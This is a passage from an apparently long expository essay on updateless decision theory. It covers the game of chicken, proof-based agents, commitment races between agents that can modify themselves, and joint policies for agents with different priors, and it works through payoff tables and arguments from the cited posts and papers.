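It might seem that Ann could avoid the crash by watching Bob's car. Suppose she can see at the last moment whether he is swerving, so she can also adopt a policy of giving way only if he isn't. If Bob swerves 95 percent of the time whatever her policy is, watching is worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, twice as much as going straight. But if Bob knows that she will give way, he has a reason not to swerve. Let m be the probability that he knows her policy and responds to it. Her options are then worth

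straight: m + 0.45(1 − m)

watch: −m + 0.90(1 − m)

Going straight is better than swerving once m is above about 18 percent. If Ann's prior puts m at 30 percent, she goes straight and keeps going even when she sees that Bob hasn't swerved. If Bob has the same prior, he does the same, and they crash even though each can see the other going straight. An updateful driver in Ann's place would swerve at the last moment.

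Exact copies can avoid this if they know they are copies. If both run the same program on the same input, they go straight with the same probability z. Assuming their random choices are independent, each gets −10z² on average, because the wins and losses cancel and only the crashes remain. This average is highest when z = 0, so UDT1.1 picks the policy of always swerving.

Even a loose likeness between the drivers is enough reason for Ann to swerve. If the other driver makes the same choice as Ann with probability q, whichever choice that is, her expected payoff is 1 − 11q for going straight and q − 1 for swerving. She should therefore swerve if q is above 1/6. She goes straight only if she expects the other driver to do the opposite of what she does more than five times in six, as a driver who predicts her policy well would. Ann and Bob are therefore in most danger when each believes the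 other is responding to them.

### Asymptotic decision theory

Researchers once thought that asymptotic decision theory (ADT), which they were developing, made this mistake. ADT considers several models of its situation, each of which predicts a payoff for each policy. It rejects any model that mispredicts the payoff ADT itself gets. It then picks the remaining model that predicts the highest payoff and follows the best policy in that model. (ADT isn't fully updateless, because it doesn't pay in counterfactual mugging.) When ADT plays chicken against a copy, one model assumes that the other driver will respond to whatever policy ADT chooses. Never swerving then looks like a sure win, and if both copies act on that model, they crash.

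*Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* disputes this result. ADT plays the game repeatedly, and it would eventually reject the model if it kept crashing while the model kept predicting a win. The other models recommend swerving. But a commenter who helped invent ADT replied that it checks only a model's predictions about ADT itself. A model could correctly predict that ADT will crash and still predict a win for a driver who simply never swerves, even though ADT never swerves either.

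The post's author replied that the original ADT paper had a continuity condition, which requires a model to give the same payoff to any two agents that end up always taking the same action. This rules out the troublesome model. The commenter agreed, so the answer seems to depend on whether ADT may consider models that break the condition. Even if ADT learns to swerve, it learns from repeated crashes, while Ann and Bob play only once.

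### Randomising and sharing a coin

Chicken has an equilibrium in which both drivers randomise, each going straight with probability 0.1. If Bob does this, Ann gets −0.1 on average whichever option she picks, so she can't gain by changing her own probability. They crash in 1 percent of games.

They can avoid crashes altogether by letting a fair coin assign the roles. On heads Ann goes straight and Bob swerves, and on tails they do the reverse.

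| How they play | Chance of a crash | Average payoff for each | Could one driver gain by changing alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 100% | −10 | yes |
| Each goes straight with probability 0.1 | 1% | −0.1 | no |
| Both swerve | 0% | 0 | yes |
| A shared coin assigns the roles | 0% | 0 | no |

With these payoffs, the coin is worth no more than an agreement that both drivers will swerve, but it is easier to keep to. A driver who expects the other to swerve would rather go straight, so both have a reason to break that agreement. Under the coin, the driver whose turn it is to go straight would lose 1 by swerving, and the driver whose turn it is to swerve would lose 9 by going straight. Game theorists call an arrangement like this a correlated equilibrium, a concept Robert Aumann introduced in 1974.

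An updateless agent can easily include the coin in its policy, since the result of the toss is just another observation. It will also swerve after losing the toss, because it judged the policy before the toss. But Ann must also expect, under her prior, that Bob is using the same coin in the same way. If each driver takes heads as their own signal to go straight, they crash on heads and both swerve on tails, for an average of −5. When it is Ann's turn to go straight, she should do so only if she is more than 90 percent sure that Bob will read the coin as she does.

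So the coin doesn't lower the threshold, but Ann now has to be confident that Bob follows the same convention, rather than that he will swerve. They can both be right that the other follows the convention, whereas without a coin they can't both go straight and both be right that the other will swerve.

Any difference between the drivers that both can see would also work, such as which of them reached the road first. Animals that compete for territory often use such a rule. In most cases the owner stands its ground and the intruder retreats, but in one species of spider the owner leaves when an intruder arrives. Either rule avoids fights if everyone follows it. Animals evolved these rules over many generations, but updateless agents that have never met or communicated would have to find the same rule in their priors.

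Ann also has to give up hope of bullying Bob. Suppose Bob will follow the coin if she does. If he would also follow it when she always goes straight, she would get 1 on heads and −10 on tails, an average of −4.5. If he would instead notice her policy and give way, she would get 1 every time. She should use the coin only if she thinks the chance of him giving way is below 9/11, or about 82 percent.

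### Making a coin out of programs

Agents that can read each other's code may not need an outside coin. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* extends modal agents, the provability-based programs that include FairBot, to other games. It proves that players who choose their programs independently can produce any pattern of joint outcomes, including those a shared coin would produce. One player picks at random from several programs, and the other players' programs identify that program and act accordingly. In chicken, Ann could toss a coin in private and submit either a program that goes straight or one that swerves. Bob's program would read hers and do the opposite.

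The theorem doesn't guarantee that this is an equilibrium, and in chicken it isn't. Ann would do better to skip the toss and always submit the program that goes straight, since Bob's program gives way to it.

They can fix this by both contributing to the toss. Each picks 0 or 1 at random and writes it into a program. When the programs read each other, Ann's goes straight if the numbers match and Bob's goes straight if they differ. Either program also goes straight if it faces anything other than its agreed partner. Neither driver can bias the toss alone, and a driver who submits some other program gets at most −1. The scheme is an equilibrium worth 0 to each driver. But Ann and Bob have to write matching programs without consulting each other. If Bob writes a slightly different version of the scheme, the programs don't recognise each other, and both go straight.

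### A driver that looks for proofs

A proposal in the comments on Demski's post needs neither a coin nor a convention. One commenter worried that other agents might exploit flaws in any decision theory people come up with. Another replied that thinking more can't make an agent exploitable, and supported this with a simple proof-based version of UDT.

For each action, this agent looks for the highest payoff u such that Peano arithmetic (PA) proves "if I take this action, I get at least u". It then takes the action with the highest guarantee. In the prisoner's dilemma against its own copy, it gets at least the payoff of mutual cooperation. In chicken, swerving guarantees at least −1 whatever the other driver does. Going straight guarantees only −10, unless the agent can prove that the other driver will swerve, which raises the guarantee to 1. So the agent swerves unless it can prove that the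 other driver will.

| The other driver's rule | Proof-based agent | Other driver | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same proof-based rule | swerves | swerves | 0 |
| Never swerve | swerves | goes straight | −1 |
| Swerve, unless the agent would swerve against a driver who never does | swerves | goes straight | −1 |
| Swerve if the agent goes straight | goes straight | swerves | 1 |
| Swerve if it can prove that the agent goes straight | goes straight | swerves | 1 |

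Let S be the statement that the agent swerves against its own copy. By the agent's rule, S is true exactly when PA has no proof of S. If PA had a proof of S, S would be false, so PA would have proved something false. As long as PA proves only true statements, then, it has no proof of S, and S is true. Both copies swerve, although PA can't prove that either will. Gödel used a sentence of the same form as S to show that some truths about numbers have no proof in PA.

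The last row of the table is also less obvious than it looks. The agent goes straight only if it finds a suitable proof, and PA can check that proof. PA therefore proves that if the agent goes straight, there is a proof that it goes straight. The other driver swerves when there is such a proof, so PA also proves that if the agent goes straight, the other driver swerves. This is the guarantee the agent was looking for, so it goes straight.

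### Can a person beat it?

The agent gives way to a mad driver who never swerves, so a clever opponent might go mad on purpose. The commenter who proposed the agent replied that a driver who was always mad differs from one who went mad in order to win, because the second driver made that choice by predicting how the agent would respond. By crashing into him, the agent can "retroactively erase the situation", since an opponent who foresaw the crash would have had no reason to go mad.

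Another commenter objected that the proposed agent doesn't do this. Suppose a person plays chicken against this agent, which has enough computing power to simulate her decisions. She can reason that if she goes straight, the agent will find that out and swerve. So she goes straight and wins. The agent's rule depends only on whether it can prove that she will swerve, so her reasons for going straight don't affect its choice.

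The first commenter conceded that the person wins, but only because she assumes that PA is consistent. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that she will swerve, and the agent would go straight. PA can't prove its own consistency, so the person can predict the agent better than the agent can predict itself, even though it has far more computing power. This is a weak defence, because if she swerves, the agent will prove it and go straight, and she gets −1 whether or not PA is consistent. So she does better to go straight if she is more than 9/11 (about 82 percent) sure that PA is consistent.

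The commenter then asked for a strategy that beats the agent without relying on that assumption, swerves against itself, and doesn't work by testing how the agent would treat some third driver. *Modal Chicken* comes close. It defines CarefulBot, which acts like the proof-based agent against itself and against drivers who always or never swerve. It also defines AstuteBot, which in effect checks whether the other driver will give way once that driver can prove that AstuteBot is going straight. According to the post, AstuteBot swerves against itself and against a driver who never swerves, but goes straight against CarefulBot, which gives way. AstuteBot doesn't fully meet the challenge because it reasons in stronger systems that assume PA is consistent. The author was new to this kind of mathematics and warned that the whole post might be nonsense.

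FairBot doesn't have this weakness in the prisoner's dilemma. It avoids being exploited by defecting against defectors, which also gets it 1 instead of 0. In chicken, an agent that avoided being exploited would never swerve when the other driver goes straight, so against a driver who never swerves, it would get −10 instead of −1.

### Ignoring what it has proved

The objector thought that the agent would need logical updatelessness, which means treating at least some proofs the way an ordinary updateless agent treats observations. If a logically updateless agent proved that the other driver was going to go straight, it would follow the policy that looked best before it found the proof, when it still seemed possible that its own policy would influence the other driver. It wouldn't take the other driver's choice as fixed and look for the best response.

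Consider only opponents who would go straight against an agent that gives way. Suppose a share w of them would swerve if they foresaw that the agent would go straight regardless, while the rest would go straight anyway. A policy of giving way gets −1 against all of them. A policy of going straight regardless is worth

w × 1 + (1 − w) × (−10) = 11w − 10

which is better if w is above 9/11, or about 82 percent. An agent whose prior puts w above that would no longer lose to the person who foresees what it will do. If she predicts it correctly, she swerves. (The agent could also go straight only some of the time, just often enough to make bullying unprofitable.)

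Nobody knows how to build such an agent in general, as the objector said. The commenter who had proposed the proof-based agent wasn't convinced that the agent needed to ignore more proofs than it already did. The objector also said that an agent may become too hard for others to predict if it thinks for longer, and so miss chances to cooperate with or exploit them. A policy of always going straight has the same weakness, because it deters only drivers who can predict it, and it works best if they take it into account before settling their own policies.

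It also fails if both drivers adopt it. Suppose each puts w at 90 percent. From the prior, going straight regardless is worth −0.1 and giving way is worth −1, so both choose the first. Each can then read the other's code and prove that the other will not swerve. The earlier proof-based agent would have swerved after finding this proof, but these two have already decided to ignore it, so both go straight and get −10.

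## Does it matter who commits first?

A driver who ignores what it has proved about the other driver gets 1 if the other gives way, but two such drivers get −10 each. So each driver wants its own policy settled before the other starts thinking about it. Kokotajlo argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that this can push agents to commit too soon, even when they would all do better if none of them hurried. He presented his claims as "vaguely stated and weakly held", though in September 2020 he added that the problem was among the most important things to be thinking about.

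### Bullies and cowards

The argument concerns agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences. Kokotajlo calls them consequentialists, using the word more narrowly than philosophers do. These agents don't care how their options came about. If somebody deliberately puts them in a bad position, they make the best of it, just as they would if they had ended up there by accident.

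This makes them bullies, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and not retaliate. It also makes them cowards, because giving in to a credible threat usually harms them less than resisting it. Reputation protects them in everyday life. Suppose a schoolboy's lunch money is worth $5 and a beating is as bad for him as losing $20. If refusing once would end the matter, he should refuse as soon as giving in would invite more than three further demands. But if the stakes are high enough, or he will never meet the bully again, the value of a reputation for refusing no longer outweighs the threatened harm.

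When two such agents meet, the one that commits first has a large advantage. Kokotajlo's examples include chicken, extortion, dividing a pie and choosing which equilibrium to play. "First" refers to logical time, as in the earlier calendar example. Each agent learns about the others along its own timeline, and at every point it gives in to the commitments it has learned of so far. An agent that thinks before committing can therefore commit too late. If Ann spends an hour working out what Bob will do, she may discover that he has committed to going straight, and she will then swerve. If she had committed before that hour, Bob might have discovered her commitment and swerved instead.

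Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may fail to foresee the crash and choose better commitments. He grants that they have a reason to think longer, but committing early also has an advantage. They may therefore commit when they know much less than they later will, and make mistakes that we could have pointed out to them.

### One commitment that covers everything

An agent could make commitments one at a time, as it thinks of situations where they would help. If it goes updateless instead, it commits to following the policy its prior favours in every situation, including those it hasn't thought of. Kokotajlo therefore expects consequentialists that can modify themselves to have strong reasons to go updateless as soon as possible.

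*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* uses this to explain the theory. Suppose a predictor threatens to publish an embarrassing secret unless the victim pays $100, but makes the threat only if it expects payment. Anyone who could commit beforehand to refusing would want to. The post suggests making one "great commitment" now, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand, and working out the details later. An agent that has made this commitment behaves like an updateless one, but doesn't have to believe that refusing is rational once the threat has arrived.

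In the post, the great commitment is good by definition, but keeping it can be very unpleasant. The main example adapts a problem by the philosopher William MacAskill. An agent must take one of two boxes. Taking the right box will cover the room in glitter, which takes hours to clean up. The left box is empty unless a predictor expected the agent to take the right box, in which case it holds a bomb that will burn the agent to death. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. Before the prediction, committing to the left box looks better unless burning to death is more than a trillion trillion times as bad as the cleaning. But an agent that has made this commitment must take the left box even if it sees a bomb inside.

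In both examples, a predictor responds to the agent's commitment. A second agent with its own commitments might not. If the blackmailer has already committed to publishing the secrets of everyone who refuses, whatever it expects them to do, a commitment to refuse no longer prevents the threat. In chicken, which commitment would have been good depends on whether the other driver has also committed. The two agents are therefore in conflict over the details that the post leaves for later.

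### Choosing when to commit

In a simple model, Ann and Bob each choose between committing early to going straight and waiting to see what the other has done. If only one commits early, the other finds out and swerves. If both commit early, they crash. If both wait, assume they avoid the crash in a way that treats them equally, such as by flipping a shared coin, and each gets 0 on average.

| | Bob commits early | Bob waits |
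|---|---|---|
| **Ann commits early** | −10, −10 | 1, −1 |
| **Ann waits** | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

These are the payoffs of chicken, with "commit early" in place of "straight" and "wait" in place of "swerve". The drivers have moved their conflict earlier without resolving it. Trying to settle it by committing in advance to when they will commit would create a third game of chicken.

An agent that waits learns more and can use what it learns, a benefit the table leaves out. Suppose this is worth v to any driver who waits, whatever the other does. If Bob commits early, Ann gets v − 1 by waiting and −10 by committing, so she should wait. If Bob waits, she gets v by waiting and 1 by committing, so she should wait if v is greater than 1. Waiting is then better for Ann whatever Bob does, and the race to commit first disappears.

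If v is less than 1, the game is still chicken. In two of its equilibria, one driver commits and the other waits. In the third, each commits early with the probability e that makes the other indifferent:

1 − 11e = v − e, so e = (1 − v)/10

| Value of waiting (v) | Chance that each commits early | Chance of a crash | Average payoff for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.25% | 0.45 |
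| 0.9 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 2 |

A worse crash makes early commitment rarer but doesn't remove the temptation. If a crash meant a loss of 100 instead of 10, e would fall to (1 − v)/100, but a driver sure that the other would wait would still commit whenever v was below 1. Evolution wouldn't eliminate early commitment either. If agents that do better become more common, early committers spread while their share of the population is below e and decline while it is above e, so a few always remain.

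### The race to the start

Demski describes the same temptation in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, writing that an updateless agent "wants to move first in every game". He then corrects this to say that the agent wants the option of moving first, since deciding earlier is never worse if one of the choices is to decide later. The agent would like to announce its commitments before anyone else can, and also to know in detail how everyone else will respond to them. If two such agents meet, each tries to understand how the other's behaviour depends on its own, and must do so without updating on what it finds. Demski calls the result a race to make the most uninformed decision.

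The two-option model doesn't capture this, because "early" is a single moment and neither driver can commit before it. Suppose instead that each driver can think for up to ten hours before they meet, and that each hour of thinking adds 0.1 to its payoff. A driver may plan to commit immediately, after any whole number of hours, or never. The first to commit gets 1 plus the value of its thinking so far. The other gives way and thinks for the full ten hours, so it gets −1 for giving way and 1 for thinking, a total of 0. If they commit at the same moment, they crash. If neither ever commits, each gets 1 for its thinking.

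If Bob plans never to commit, Ann does best by committing after nine hours, which gets her 1.9. If Bob expects this, he does better to commit after eight. Ann then prefers seven, and so on down to zero. In the only equilibrium where both drivers have definite plans, one commits at once, without thinking, while the other stands ready to commit after one hour. The first gets 1 and the second gets 0. Each would have got 1 if nobody had raced, so racing leaves the loser worse off and the winner no better off.

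Kokotajlo compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game and take the larger share of a pot or let the pot grow. Both gain if the pot grows for a long time, but each wants to stop just before the other does, so a first player who reasons backwards from the end stops immediately.

The drivers wait longer to commit when thinking is more valuable. If each hour is worth 0.5, the loser still gets −1 + 5 = 4, so neither driver has any reason to commit before six hours have passed, and in equilibrium one of them commits after six or seven. But the temptation to commit first disappears entirely only when an hour is worth at least 1. Ten hours at 0.9 each are worth 9, far more than the prize for going first, yet Ann would still give up the last hour to get ahead of a driver who plans never to commit. Agents can therefore race to commit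 even when they value thinking highly, provided that each step ahead means giving up only a little of it.

### Harder decisions in less time

Moving earlier also makes the decision harder. A driver who already knows what the other will do has two options, to swerve or to go straight. A driver who chooses in advance how to respond to each of the other's actions has four rules to compare. If the other driver also uses one of these four rules, and the first driver wants to respond to the rule instead of the action, the first driver has 16 options. If the other driver chooses among those 16 as well, a driver who wants to respond to that choice has 65,536. Demski points out that agents who each try to choose at a higher level than the other face ever larger decisions, but must also decide early, and therefore faster and more simply, so that others can predict them. He sees little difference between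 two agents choosing policies early and two agents choosing actions late, except that the first two have more options and less time.

Letting the agent decide later doesn't solve this, because it must still decide whether to wait. Dai's UDT2, another version of the theory, chooses how long to think before it settles on a policy. This works only if the agent's early beliefs are accurate enough for it to recognize how unreliable they are. Logical induction is the best available method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that an agent hasn't yet settled, but Demski notes that it guarantees almost nothing about beliefs formed after a short time.

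The two-option model shows how this could go wrong. Suppose waiting is really worth 2 to Ann, so she should wait whatever Bob does. But she has hardly begun to think, and she assumes that waiting is worth nothing. If she also believes that Bob is 5 percent likely to commit early, committing looks worth 1 − 0.55 = 0.45 and waiting looks worth −0.05. She commits, and so she never does the thinking by which she would have learned how much waiting was worth.

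The commenter under Demski's post who worried about exploitable flaws in decision theories suggested that agents should put superhuman amounts of computation into philosophy before they put any into a particular decision theory. An agent that does this risks being too slow to make the necessary commitments, which is one of the possible flaws the commenter listed.

### Is there any hurry?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that the agents aren't short of time. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) According to the post, an agent has only two deadlines, and neither is urgent. It must commit before it simulates the others and reads their commitments, and before its own thinking becomes too long for the others to simulate. Ann can think about chicken, fairness and her own goals for as long as she likes, provided she doesn't look at Bob.

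If that is right, the ten-hour model makes the race look worse than it is. In that model, a driver who is still thinking when the other commits learns of the commitment and gives way. An agent that can keep itself from learning this loses nothing by taking its time. The drivers might still crash, since neither knows what the other has chosen, but they would have thought carefully first.

The post's author soon began to doubt this, because an agent deciding what to commit to may accidentally imagine the other side accurately enough to be influenced by it. The author still gave the solution a 75 percent chance of working, but three days later found what might be a fatal flaw.

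Some opponents are so simple, or committed so early, that they never considered how anyone would respond. The post calls them "rocks with ultimatums". Suppose Ann has committed never to give way, and now considers making an exception for drivers who committed before they could take her exception into account. Whenever she meets one, giving way gets her −1 instead of −10. The exception can't make such drivers more common, since by definition they didn't know about it, so she should add it. But if all careful agents add it, a driver who commits without thinking will win against them, as long as it doesn't know why it wins. This brings back the race to commit first, and rewards agents for committing before they understand that race.

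The post had earlier dismissed rocks because they are either powerless or made by cleverer agents, in which case one should deal with their makers. A commenter defended a similar view, arguing that refusing a rock's ultimatum can't influence the rock but does punish the earlier decision to become one. If many agents turn themselves into rocks and hide where they came from, others will grow suspicious of all rocks and refuse them. The author thought this might be right, but only if an agent's refusal can affect minds too simple to simulate the agent. That might happen if both sides' decisions come from the same simple reasoning, but it is far from certain.

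### Commitments that others can see

Committing first achieves nothing if the other side doesn't find out. In the two-option model, Bob always learns of Ann's early commitment if he waits. Suppose instead that he learns of it only with probability r and otherwise relies on the shared coin. Committing early against a driver who waits is then worth 5.5r − 4.5, and waiting is worth v. If waiting has no value of its own (v = 0), this is the earlier choice between bullying Bob and using the coin, and committing is better only if r is above about 82 percent. If v is 0.5, r has to be above about 91 percent.

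People rarely manage this. The philosopher David Gauthier described them as translucent, meaning that others can judge their intentions better than by guessing but never with certainty. They also struggle to bind themselves. Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. He himself once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is glad he couldn't commit to it.

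One objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare in human society, so artificial agents might avoid them too. Kokotajlo replies that an artificial agent could bind itself by altering its own code, that others could more easily verify the change, and that some of these agents would be harder to retaliate against. Such an agent may also have less reason to protect its reputation, since it may not expect to live among equals who would bully it once it had shown weakness. He adds that people do make brutal threats and fight costly wars, especially where no authority can stop them. Another objection is that an agent foolish enough to rush into a commitment would fall for many other bad arguments for acting quickly, so it would be too incompetent to do much harm. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but doesn't want to rely on it.

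Existing AI systems may not predict each other well enough for any of this. *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan 2025) is about agents that influence each other without communicating or having any other causal effect on one another. In a comment on related work with language models, Chan noted that some models reason about superrationality, which seems to help them avoid defecting against identical copies. But cooperation between different models also requires other, possibly quite advanced, capabilities. A model that lacks them and expects others to reason as it does may cooperate and get exploited, and Chan saw some evidence that GPT-5 had this weakness. A model that commits because it expects others to foresee the commitment also depends on predicting them correctly, and in chicken a wrong prediction leads to a crash.

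### Learning and bargaining position

A researcher who worked with Demski on these questions sees the commitment race as a case of a more general trade-off. Learning helps an agent act well in its situation, but letting its actions depend on what it learns can weaken its position.

The trade-off also arises with a single agent. Suppose Omega bases counterfactual mugging on whether the trillionth digit of pi is odd or even, instead of on a coin. An agent with no idea which it is would commit to paying, which is worth $450 as before. If it first works out the digit and acts on the result, it will refuse to pay when the digit is one for which Omega asks for money, so it loses the $450. It therefore has a reason not to let the digit influence its decision. But it may need the digit for other purposes, and it usually can't tell in advance which facts will be useful and which will leave it worse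 off. If it could, it could work out the digit whenever it needed it and then forget it.

In chicken, Ann benefits from knowing what Bob will do. But if she watches him and gives way when necessary, as in the earlier example, and Bob can predict this, he controls her action by choosing his own. He can have the same control even if she never sees his car, because she may learn what he will do by simulating him roughly or just thinking about his incentives. She may therefore prefer to commit while her ideas about him are still vague.

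Ann can't protect herself from Bob by learning everything first and deciding afterwards which information to use. Suppose her rule is to ignore any fact that would weaken her position, and she learns that Bob is going straight. She gets −1 if she uses this fact and −10 if she ignores it, so she uses it and swerves. Bob could have predicted that, so he has the same control as before. She could instead decide beforehand to ignore his move whatever it turns out to be. Bob then can't exploit her, but she has made the decision from her prior, without the benefit of anything she later learned.

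If an agent's procedure for choosing which information to use depends on that information, others can exploit it, and if it doesn't, the agent might as well have committed at the start. Many decision theories update on some kinds of facts and not others, but somebody still has to choose which kinds.

### Does an updateless agent have anything to fear from information?

Some defenders of updateless decision theory reject this description. They think an updateless agent doesn't need to stay ignorant, because it responds to whatever it learns as its earlier self would have wanted, and so won't act against its own plans. The only exception would be if an opponent punished it merely for having learned something, and the opponent would normally lose by doing so. On this view, an agent that is afraid to look at Bob's car isn't properly updateless, because it expects to respond badly to what it sees.

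The researcher who described the trade-off accepts this and concedes that talk of frightened agents was a caricature. An updateless Ann can look at Bob's car, but she has to decide in advance whether her action should depend on what she sees. Her prior determines the answer. If it makes her confident enough that Bob will know her policy and respond to it, she should go straight whatever she sees. Otherwise she should watch and give way if necessary. No rule about which information to use works for every prior. She also has to decide before she has learned much about Bob, and she may decide wrongly.

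Another participant in the debate proposed treating the problem as a bug. If an agent calculates that learning some fact would lower its expected payoff, there must be a case in which it expects to handle the fact badly. The agent can find that case and commit to acting differently there. At worst it can do what it would have done without knowing the fact, so information should never hurt it.

The reply is that only a completely updateless agent has this protection in every case, and such an agent keeps all the mistakes in its prior. For example, neither of the two drivers who crashed after reading each other's code was harmed by learning that the other would go straight, since both did what they would have done without knowing it, but they still got −10 each.

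### Updating on computations only

A possible compromise is to update on the results of calculations but not on observations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking, so it doesn't need to commit before it has thought. It still pays in ordinary counterfactual mugging, because the result of a coin toss is an observation. In the version with the digit of pi, it refuses to pay once it has calculated that the digit is unfavorable, and so forgoes the $450. The person who proposed the compromise accepted this loss, doubting that such cases are common. They added that an agent that foresaw such a case could bind itself another way, such as by building another agent to act for it.

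Critics first question the distinction. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that there is no sharp line between truths that depend only on meaning or logic and truths that depend on how the world is. The proposal's defender replied that an agent can draw the line for itself, between what it senses and what it calculates. That may be enough to write the program, but the results can look arbitrary. Suppose Ann's policy is to go straight whatever she sees Bob do. If she runs a copy of his program and finds that he will go straight, she swerves. If she finds out by watching his car, she goes straight and they crash. Demski, who also wants agents to update on reasoning but not on observations, is uncomfortable treating the two differently and suspects that there is no clean division between them.

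The other criticism is that not everyone will adopt the compromise. An agent that updates on its calculations works out that a committed opponent will go straight, and gives way, like the driver who waits in the two-option model. An agent that ignores its calculations is like the driver who commits early. Two agents that both accept the compromise get 0 each, plus whatever their thinking is worth. But an agent that is confident the other has accepted it can gain by ignoring its own calculations, unless thinking is worth more than 1 to it. The defender was willing to lose to such agents now and then, and asked why it should matter if a few of them exist. At these payoffs, an agent that accepts the compromise loses 1 when it meets one of them, and two of them that meet each other lose 10 each.

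## What if the agents start from different priors?

Slepnev's proof that a shared goal makes the best joint policy stable doesn't cover players with different priors. Such players can have the same goal and still rank the joint policies in opposite orders, so disagreeing about the world can be enough to put them in conflict. In chicken, by contrast, the trouble came from what the drivers believed about each other.

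### One goal and two priors

Alice and Bob are back in their separate rooms with two buttons each, and they share whatever they win. This time a coin toss follows their choices. If both press button 1, they win $100 on heads. If both press button 2, they win $100 on tails. Otherwise they win nothing. The coin is slightly bent. Alice thinks heads is 90 percent likely, and Bob thinks it is only 10 percent likely. The table gives Alice's expected winnings under her prior, then Bob's under his.

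| | Bob presses 1 | Bob presses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice presses 1** | 90, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice presses 2** | 0, 0 | 10, 90 |

Alice's favourite joint policy is for both to press button 1, and Bob's is for both to press button 2. If each follows their own favourite, they press different buttons and win nothing however the coin lands. Either would have done better, even by their own prior, to press the other's button for an expected $10.

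Matching on either button is an equilibrium, but Alice and Bob prefer different ones. Alice should press button 1 unless she is at least 90 percent sure that Bob won't. In a third equilibrium, they randomise, each pressing their own preferred button nine times in ten, but this is worth only $9 to each. They could instead use a second coin, which both believe is fair, to pick the button. This is worth $50 to each if both expect the other to follow the coin.

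The conflict disappears if they see how the bent coin landed before they press. The policy "press 1 on heads and 2 on tails" then wins $100 every time. It is best under both priors, because button 1 is the right choice on heads no matter how unlikely heads was.

A hint about the coin may not end the conflict. Suppose Alice and Bob see a signal that is right 80 percent of the time, and it points to heads. By Alice's prior, the chance that the coin is heads and the signal points to heads is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the chance that the coin is tails and the signal points to heads is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so she wants both to press button 1. Bob's figures are 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so he still wants button 2. They agree to follow the signal only if it is right more than 90 percent of the time. Updateful agents with these priors would have the same conflict and need equally good evidence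 to end it.

### A trade between heads and tails

Seeing the coin doesn't always help. Suppose Alice and Bob now have separate purses. On heads, Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $3. On tails, Bob can pay $1 to give Alice $3. Both see the coin before deciding whether to pay. Each can also predict the other, and pays only if the other would have paid had the coin landed differently.

Updateful agents never make this trade, but updateless agents may, since each of them plays the part of Omega in the other's counterfactual mugging. If Alice's prior probability of heads is h and Bob's is k, the trade is worth

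to Alice: 3(1 − h) − h = 3 − 4h

to Bob: 3k − (1 − k) = 4k − 1

Alice therefore wants it if h is below 3/4, and Bob wants it if k is above 1/4.

| Alice's probability of heads | Bob's probability of heads | Worth to Alice | Worth to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | $1 | $1 |
| 10% | 90% | $2.60 | $2.60 |
| 90% | 10% | −$0.60 | −$0.60 |
| 90% | 90% | −$0.60 | $2.60 |

In the second row, the agents' different priors make them more eager to trade, because each expects to be the one who gets paid. In the third row, each expects to be the one who pays, so they don't trade.

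Alice also refuses in the last row, even though she and Bob agree about the coin, but they can fix this by changing the terms. If she pays only one time in five when the coin lands heads, while Bob always pays on tails, the deal is worth $0.12 to her and $0.44 to him. No such change works in the third row, because each agent gains only if the other's policy is to pay more than three times as often as their own, which can't be true for both.

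In the button game, they only needed to know how the coin landed. In the trade, the decision still depends on how likely each of them had thought heads was, even if Alice is certain that the coin landed heads and Bob agrees.

### Critch's shifting weights

Suppose the two agents settle on a joint policy. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what such a policy must look like if it is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy is a Pareto improvement on it. In the paper, two players build a machine to act for both of them, but the result is about policies, so it also applies to agents that carry out a joint policy themselves.

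The players begin with weights w₁ and w₂, which add up to 1 and reflect how much each one's interests count. After the machine observes o, it takes the action that maximises

w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂[U₂ | o]

P₁(o) is the probability player 1 gave in advance to the machine observing o, given what the machine has done so far. E₁[U₁ | o] is player 1's expected utility given o, according to player 1's own beliefs. The second term is defined the same way for player 2. So the machine judges each player's interests by that player's beliefs, and it gives more weight to the player who gave a higher probability to what it observed.

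In the proof, the players can choose between policies at random at the start, so the pairs of expected utilities they can reach form a convex shape, one without dents. Any point on its outer edge maximises some weighted sum of the two players' expected utilities. Critch treats the weights as the probabilities of an imaginary coin that picks one player, whose beliefs then describe the world and whose utility counts. Maximising the weighted sum is the same as acting optimally for a single agent that doesn't know how the coin landed, and Bayes' rule gives the factors P₁(o) and P₂(o). Critch suggests that a person who acted on such a mixture might feel that observing the world was answering moral questions.

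These factors are familiar from updateless reasoning. When an agent updates on o, it divides its remaining probabilities by P(o) so that they add up to 1. For a single agent, this scales the value of every option by the same amount, so its choice stays the same. Two agents with different priors would divide by different numbers, which would change the relative weight of their interests. They don't do this division when they choose a joint policy from their priors. If they share a prior, the two factors are always equal and the original weights still apply, which is Harsanyi's result about adding up people's utilities.

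Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, illustrate the rule with a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values the whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what colour it is, but Alice is 90 percent sure that it will be red and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green. Splitting the cake gives each 20. If the robot instead gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 by their own beliefs.

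If the weights start at ½ each and the cake is red, they become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob, once rescaled to add up to 1. The robot compares:

- the whole cake to Alice: 0.9 × 30 = 27
- half each: 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20
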